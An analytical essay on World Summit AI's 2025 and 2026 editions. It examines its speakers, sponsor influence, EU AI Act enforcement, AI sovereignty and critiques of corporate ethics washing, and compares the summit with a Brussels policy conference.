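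World Summit AI's *2026 speakers* lists about 265 people. It gives their roles and, for many, a biography, but not their sessions, and it doesn't prove that everyone listed attended. It doesn't include anyone from the AI Office, Catelijne Muller, or Sean Musch, who gave the 2025 talk on implementing the Act.

Unlike the 2025 programme, the list includes an official who was preparing to supervise companies under the Act. Sven Stevenson directs the coordination of algorithmic oversight at the Dutch Data Protection Authority. According to his biography, his department was heavily involved in preparing Dutch supervision. He could have explained how the Dutch authorities would divide the work, though the rules most companies would ask him about were still 14 months away.

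Anu Talus chairs the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities and makes sure they apply data protection law consistently. The board does not enforce the AI Act but has often commented on it. In January 2026 the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus. They supported simpler procedures but warned against weakening protection of fundamental rights, and were concerned about the delay to the rules for high-risk systems.

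Amma Asante chairs the Dutch Media Authority, which supervises broadcasters, video services and large online video creators under media law. Her work overlaps with the Act mainly where creators publish deepfakes. Sara Rendtorff-Smith heads the OECD's division for AI and emerging technologies. The OECD cannot bind companies, but its 2019 AI principles have influenced many national policies. EU lawmakers also based the Act's definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's.

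Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament until 2019 and now a fellow at Stanford, has worked on both themes. In her book *The Tech Coup* (2024), she argued that democracies had let technology companies take over too many public functions. She also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Her group dealt with how companies should manage risk internally, the issue the Commission later raised with OpenAI and Anthropic.

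The sharpest disagreement on the list was about who should supply Europe's technology. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, chairs the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, which wants Europe to build more of its own digital infrastructure. In 2025 about a hundred European companies and organisations backed EuroStack in an open letter urging public bodies to "buy European". Sasha Rubel leads generative AI policy in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS would lose public contracts under a strict version of that policy. It argues that customers can have sovereignty on its services, and in January 2026 it opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, with staff based in the EU.

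Daniel Friedlaender, another speaker on the list, runs the European office of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Amazon, which helps fund CCIA, also had an employee on the list. In June 2025, CCIA urged EU leaders to pause the Act's implementation, and the Omnibus gave it part of the delay it wanted. CCIA has also long opposed sovereignty requirements that would shut foreign cloud companies out of European contracts.

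Bernardo Correia, Portugal's secretary of state for digitalisation, could speak for a government that has to choose between suppliers. According to his biography, the government is responsible for a national sovereign cloud plan and AMALIA, a large language model developed in Portugal for European Portuguese. Before joining the government, he spent 17 years at Google, nine of them as its country director.

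### Safety speakers and two sessions on power

OpenAI's link to the summit was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on the company's board. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI tests and releases its models, so he was unusually well placed to discuss the Hugging Face incident, though he may have had legal reasons not to. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security, so he has a business interest in the subject. Anthropic's Daisy Hollman works on the company's coding tool, not on safety policy.

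Sam Ramadori is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is trying to develop AI that answers questions without pursuing its own goals and that could act as a check on AI agents. The list also includes Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, and Ana Lucic, who works on AI safety at the University of Amsterdam.

Two session titles suggest how the organisers wanted these people to approach regulation. World Summit AI's *First Look* (2026), an email from May, describes "Who shapes AI's destiny? Power, control and responsibility" as a session on how leading AI companies, regulators and the defence sector compete to set the rules for large-scale AI agents. This description treats regulators as equals of the companies they regulate. That is fair as an account of the politics, since companies lobbied hard over the Act,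 but legally the Commission can order a provider to change its conduct. "The Building Blocks of Sovereign AI" was to cover how countries are assembling computing power, data and cloud services. The email did not assign speakers to either session, and there is no public record of what anyone said at them.

The only news report on the summit's content, *एम्स्टर्डम में AI समिट* (2026), came from CRI Hindi, the Hindi service of China's state radio. It mentioned rogue AI agents, a possible AI bubble and AI's effects on society as discussion topics. It also reported that Simon See, a senior Nvidia executive, had expressed the company's support for open-source models.

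### What sovereignty adds to a debate about rules

The AI Act sets conditions for selling and using AI in Europe, but it cannot force anyone to supply AI there. A Dutch hospital that relies on an American model, even one that meets every European requirement, has no remedy under the Act if the US government restricts exports of the model or the provider doubles the price. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a conference announcement, the Swiss research centre C4DT pointed to two such shocks early that year: export controls on the most advanced US models and unpredictable AI costs.

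Dependence can also weaken enforcement. The Commission can remove a dangerous model from the EU market, but it would hesitate to do so if thousands of European companies had no substitute.

Sovereignty also involves public procurement. Governments are large customers, and their contracts can require things that the Act does not, such as storage in the EU, the right to move to another supplier, or European ownership. A supplier can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. AWS's German data centres keep data in Europe, but the parent company remains subject to American law, which is why EuroStack's supporters care about who owns the supplier. A ministry that asks for "sovereign AI" without specifying which kind could get a European-owned supplier or an American-owned one that stores data in Europe.

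The third addition is infrastructure. World Summit AI reported in August that the Commission had opened a call for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan was stalling by the time of the summit in November. Even if the plan succeeded, Europe would still be dependent in other ways. Open-source models of the kind Nvidia supports let a country run AI on its own machines, but those machines will probably contain Nvidia's chips.

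### Whose control?

A sovereign system can still treat people unfairly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. One of its tools was a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account, as Amnesty International documented in 2021. The tax authority was a Dutch public body using the model on Dutch residents under Dutch law, so more national control over technology would not have helped the parents. They needed an explanation, a way to appeal and an official willing to overrule the score.

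Researchers and campaigners have raised this problem in workshops at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. IGF's *AI Sovereignty for Whom?* (2025) dealt with whether sovereignty should belong to large platforms, states or people. The description of IGF's *AI at a crossroads between sovereignty and sustainability* (2025) referred to communities that have to protect themselves "with and against governments". World Summit AI's definition, by contrast, is about nations, regions and economic sectors. It includes control over "rules", which could cover people's rights, but it does not mention the people on whom governments and companies use AI.

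The postponement of the high-risk rules makes this omission more serious. Those rules do more than any other part of the Act for job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants. Until December 2027, these people must rely mainly on older laws on discrimination and data protection. World Summit AI did invite at least two speakers who could have raised their case: David Nolan, who investigates governments' and companies' use of algorithms for Amnesty, and Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society.

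## Do commercial AI conferences frame ethics to suit industry?

The best-known critics of corporate AI ethics do not mention World Summit AI, and they seldom write about trade events at all. They write about company ethics boards, university research and academic conferences. Applied to commercial conferences, their criticism comes down to four claims:

- sponsors get time on stage
- ethics becomes a product or a competitive advantage
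- speakers discuss how to adopt AI or comply with the law, and seldom whether to build a system at all
- the people whom AI affects, and the officials who enforce the rules, are scarce.

Any of these can be true without the others. An organiser that never sold a speaking slot could still have a programme full of vendors because vendors apply most often.

### Where the criticism comes from

Ben Wagner, who studies technology governance, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies were promoting ethics as a softer alternative to binding law. There are so many ethical frameworks that a company can pick one that suits what it already does, which Wagner called "ethics shopping". He still wanted companies to work on ethics, but to involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain their decisions and justify their choice of standards. He also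 wanted them to say how their commitments relate to existing law, and never to treat ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.

Wagner wrote before the AI Act. A code of ethics cannot exempt a company from a duty that already applies, but the company can still cite the code to argue that new rules are unnecessary or that existing ones can be delayed.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies engage in "ethics washing", using talk of ethics to look responsible or put off binding rules without changing their conduct. But she also criticised those who dismiss all technology ethics because companies misuse it, since moral reasoning is still a way to work out whether a product or policy is justified. If she is right, knowing who sponsored a session is not enough to judge its content.

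In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. They searched the CVs of computer scientists at four leading North American universities for money from 14 large technology companies. Of the 33 who worked on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 58% had received grants or similar support, and 32 had some financial tie when internships, sabbaticals and joint posts were included. This broader count gives a summer internship the same weight as a large grant, and it cannot show that money changed anyone's conclusions. They also found that all but one of the ethics or fairness workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company.

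*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, makes a related case about FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It draws on medicine and public health, where companies that pay for research on their own products have created serious conflicts of interest, and urges FAccT to deal with its own conflicts. The comparison with a trade event is imperfect, because people expect independent scrutiny from an academic conference. A visitor to World Summit AI who hears a consulting firm praise AI can allow for the firm's interest, provided they know about the sponsorship.

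Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence on policy, more than named lobbying or the funding of academics. This finding reflects experts' concerns rather than measured influence, but agenda-setting is the channel closest to what conference organisers do when they choose which problems get a session.

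In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, examined the 143 members of the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Some imbalance is to be expected because companies employ many of the people with the necessary expertise, but these standards will largely determine what the high-risk rules mean in practice. In October 2025, the same group and Germany's LobbyControl added up the budgets that technology companies and their associations declare in the EU's lobbying register. The total for lobbying on all digital policy was €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023.

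Companies with that sort of access hardly need a trade fair to help them change the law. If the summit has influence, it is probably on what the managers who attend come to see as normal practice.

### Sponsors on stage

EY called itself the "headline sponsor" of the 2025 edition. According to World Summit AI's published programme, the firm's staff took part in at least seven sessions.

| Session (titles shortened) | Minutes | EY's part |
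|---|---|---|
| AI for Good, main stage | 20 | Talk by its global chief innovation officer, Joe Depa |
| Strategic leadership in the AI era, main stage | 40 | One of four panellists |
| The power of tech convergence, main stage | 20 | Interviewer |
| When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts | 40 | Moderator |
| The GATE assessment | 20 | Joint session with the data company Snowflake |
| Agentic ROI through AI-ready data | 35 | Breakout session with Nvidia and an insurer |
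| Humanoid robotics strategies | 40 | Breakout session with Nvidia |

These sessions lasted 215 minutes, slightly longer than the whole responsible AI track. EY shared most of that time with others, but its role as moderator may have mattered as much as its talk. In "When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", officials from the OECD and the UN's climate body and a policy director from Microsoft discussed how AI could help with development and climate goals. Tim Grosser, who managed EY's alliance with Nvidia, moderated the session. A moderator from outside the industry might have been more likely to ask about the energy AI consumes.

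None of this proves that EY bought its slots. World Summit AI's *Commercial Partners*, a page for prospective sponsors, promises that partners can "run content and activations that open doors with target accounts", meaning potential customers. The last of its four reasons to sign up is to "lead and contribute to conversations shaping responsible and transformative AI". So the organiser advertises influence over the discussion of responsible AI as a benefit of sponsorship, but the page gives no prices and does not promise anyone a talk.

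World Summit AI's *Get on Board* presents speaking and sponsorship as separate routes. Sponsors negotiate a "bespoke" package, while speakers join a waiting list that the organiser says is three years long, with thousands of submissions a year. A headline sponsor probably doesn't have to wait three years, though a firm of EY's size might well be invited on its merits. The organiser's sister events link sponsorship and speaking a little more explicitly. World Summit AI Americas' *Commercial Partners* lets sponsors host a workshop, and World Summit AI Qatar's *Become a Commercial Partner* offers them workshops and "thought leadership".

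Some competitors openly sell stage time. The AI Summit London's *2025 Sponsorship & Partnership Opportunities* lists a main-stage keynote, panel places and solo talks as package benefits, along with sales leads from the speaking slots. The AI Conference's *Sponsorship* offers "sponsored sessions and keynotes" for 2026. The practice is familiar enough that HumanX Amsterdam, another commercial AI event, advertised its opposition to the "pay-to-play" model in a press release carried by SpaceDaily. These examples make it plausible that World Summit AI does something similar, but they are not evidence that it does.

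Sponsors also don't all want the same thing. The City of Amsterdam, the summit's headline host partner for 2026, describes AI more soberly than most of the companies on the World Summit AI page do. Its entry there calls AI "intensive automation rather than (super) human intelligence".

### Ethics as something to sell

The claim that ethics becomes a product is easier to confirm, because the sellers advertise it. EY used its page about the summit to promote an article titled "How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge", which recommends closing a "confidence gap" to boost adoption. The organisers also scheduled a workshop on compliance as a competitive advantage. *Sponsorship Opportunities*, from a separate trade event called Responsible AI Summit, invites companies to showcase their expertise and generate leads.

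Several of the summit's 2026 partners sell help with complying with the EU AI Act. According to World Summit AI, YAGHMA offers software that assesses AI systems against the Act, collects evidence and produces reports for auditors. Rinascai provides an "AI Officer as a Service", and Aurora Trust has a self-service governance platform. All three are in the start-up or accelerator categories, well below the headline tier, so compliance vendors are unlikely to dictate the programme.

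Selling ethics is not wrong in itself, and it works when a bad product hurts the buyer. A hospital that insists on evidence before buying a diagnostic tool gives the maker a reason to test it properly, and a vendor that can supply the evidence deserves to win the contract. Selling ethics works much less well when the harm falls on other people. An employer that buys a hiring tool may never find out that it rejects good applicants with foreign names, and the applicants are not the vendor's customers. The business case for ethics is weakest for people like these applicants, who most need legal protection.

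BSI's certification of Miro meets Wagner's condition on independent oversight. The abstract of the Financial Times session mentions no such oversight, and the only person it mentions from outside the group is the academic who helped to present the policy.

### How to adopt, and whether to build

Most business sessions in the 2025 programme treated adoption as the goal, and some abstracts presented trust as a way to achieve it. The panel "Making AI stick" was meant to teach managers to "build trust, reduce resistance" and lower the risks of adoption. Matt Wood of PwC was to argue in a main-stage talk that confidence fuels adoption. These abstracts present resistance as an obstacle, but it could also be useful information. For example, nurses who refuse to use a triage tool may have noticed that it makes mistakes.

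Robbie Jerrom of Red Hat did raise the question of whether to build AI systems in the responsible AI track, though not about any particular system. The futurist Jason Snyder had a main-stage slot to question how much of life people should automate. In "Small models, big impact", Nhi Corcoran, the founder of Nū Data, planned to criticise the industry's resource use and concentration of power and to argue for smaller models.

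Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, was to present figures on AI chip manufacturing. According to his abstract, emissions from the electricity used to make the chips grew by more than 350% between 2023 and 2024. His talk was in the "AI for Humanity" track, at the same time as an EY partner's interview with a technology executive on the main stage.

The programme included doubts about AI, but most of them were about the industry as a whole, which is comfortable for exhibitors. Unlike a talk against oversized models, a session on whether employers should stop using a specific kind of hiring software might cost someone in the hall a sale.

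### Who was missing

No speaker in 2025 came from a body that supervises companies, and only one in 2026 was an official preparing for that role. Speakers affected by AI are harder to count, because AI affects everyone in some way. A narrower test is whether the people with the most to lose from a product spoke in the session about it.

At World Summit AI in 2025, the chief executive of EverWorker and the head of AI at Prosus each gave a main-stage keynote about building an "AI workforce". In its abstract, EverWorker promised realistic expectations about cost savings. Neither speaker shared the stage with a union representative or an employee.

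Jeremy Davis, a founding member of the band Paramore, opened the second day's debates in a session on why AI developers should pay royalties. The other guest was the chief operating officer of Monarrch, which sells a system for paying those royalties and demonstrated it during the session. The moderator, Matthew Blakemore, was also Monarrch's European regional director, according to the description of another session in the same programme. Davis's grievance was real, since developers have trained models on musicians' work without paying them, but the format favoured one company's solution. A musician who wanted the right to refuse such use altogether would have tested the idea better.

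Ticket prices may keep some people out of the audience too. World Summit AI's *Choose Your Ticket* lists the standard 2026 ticket at €1,699 plus tax. Charities, academics and students can get discounts, which help campaigners attend but don't give them a place on a panel.

### Karen Hao's talk

The strongest evidence against the criticism is that World Summit AI gave the opening talk of its 2025 edition to Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a book on OpenAI and the industry around it. The organiser handed out free copies at a signing and later published her slides.

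In her abstract, Hao argues that Silicon Valley, led by OpenAI, has persuaded people that generative AI and artificial general intelligence are the way to abundance. In her view, many of the benefits people hope for, such as better healthcare or a faster shift to renewable energy, come from older kinds of machine learning. A few companies have gathered so much power and wealth that she calls them empires, and she sees them as a threat to democracy.

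Hao argues that AI companies, like colonial empires, take resources that are not theirs, including the work of writers and artists. They rely on cheap labour, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for an OpenAI safety filter. They also hire or fund so many researchers that they shape what the public knows about AI, a point close to the Abdallas' argument. They justify all this as a race that a good empire must win against an evil one. Hao acknowledges that AI companies do not use the open violence of colonial rule.

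Hao's account of labour and of control over research is the more convincing part of her argument, and it does not depend on the word "empire". Her claim about benefits was too sweeping even in October 2025. The summit's programme included CuspAI, which uses generative models to design new materials and so does not fit a neat division between useful old methods and overhyped new ones. Hao could fairly answer that she prefers this kind of specialised tool for chemists to a giant general-purpose model.

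Hao's talk probably had little effect on the rest of the summit. She had 20 minutes, and the programme lists no respondent. The next speaker was a managing director at Google Cloud, who spoke on how large-scale models drive growth. About two hours later, an Oracle vice president was scheduled to describe how Stargate, the data-centre project it is building with OpenAI, is "pushing the frontiers of AI". Vultr does not mention Hao in its account of the summit and reports that "optimism prevailed". That is one vendor's impression, and Hao may have persuaded many people in the hall.

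An organiser can also gain from inviting a critic, who attracts an audience and makes the event look open-minded. The invitation may still be sincere. But organisers who wanted the criticism to be taken seriously could have put Hao and the Google executive on stage together and asked them to respond to each other.

### Reaching the people who buy AI

There is a good case for critics to speak at an event like this, because if they stay away, vendors will explain the ethics by themselves. World Summit AI describes its audience as "AI buyers, builders and decision-makers", and these people can act on what they hear. A head of procurement who learns to ask for error rates by age or ethnicity can change what a vendor tests without a new law. Speaking there also lets Hao reach technology managers, who probably agree with her less often than her readers do.

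Regulators have a similar reason to come. Most companies want to obey the law, and many do not know which of their systems the EU AI Act covers. World Summit AI promoted regulators and policymakers as an attraction of the 2026 edition, so the organiser evidently expects its audience to want to hear from them. Practical advice on compliance can protect people, for example by leading a bank to check its credit model before using it. But managers may come to treat the legal minimum as the whole of ethics and ignore problems the Act does not cover.

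### A policy conference in Brussels

A comparison with a different kind of event helps to show which of these faults come from being a trade event. Forum Global runs the International AI Summit, a one-day policy conference in Brussels that also seeks sponsors. Its 2025 edition took place on 11 December, two months after World Summit AI. Forum Europe's *The International AI Summit 2025* (2025) announced an opening panel on changes to the AI Act with

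- Kilian Gross, head of the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance
- Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-chaired its working group on AI
- Nikolaj Munch Andersen of Denmark's foreign ministry
- Laetitia Cailleteau of Accenture
- Tjade Stroband of Microsoft.

Companies could question an official responsible for enforcement, and he could answer or contradict them in public. The responsible AI track near Amsterdam had nothing comparable that year. The difference continued in 2026, when Forum Global listed 33 confirmed speakers, 14 of them from EU institutions or governments and 10 from industry. The officials included the head of Spain's AI supervisory agency and Gross's successor at the Commission.

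But the framing in Brussels was at least as friendly to industry. According to Forum Europe, the 2025 panel was to assess Europe's move from a mainly regulatory approach to one that favours innovation, and a workshop that day covered obstacles to innovation under the Act. Nobody on the panel spoke for consumers, workers or people treated unfairly by an AI system. ALLAI's 2021 panel at World Summit AI was less corporate than this one.

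The lack of enforcers and the large number of product sessions therefore seem typical of a trade event, while the neglect of affected people is more widespread. Forum Global sorted its 2026 speakers into six categories, none of them for civil society. It offered free entry to officials and accredited journalists but not to charities, which could get a discount at World Summit AI.
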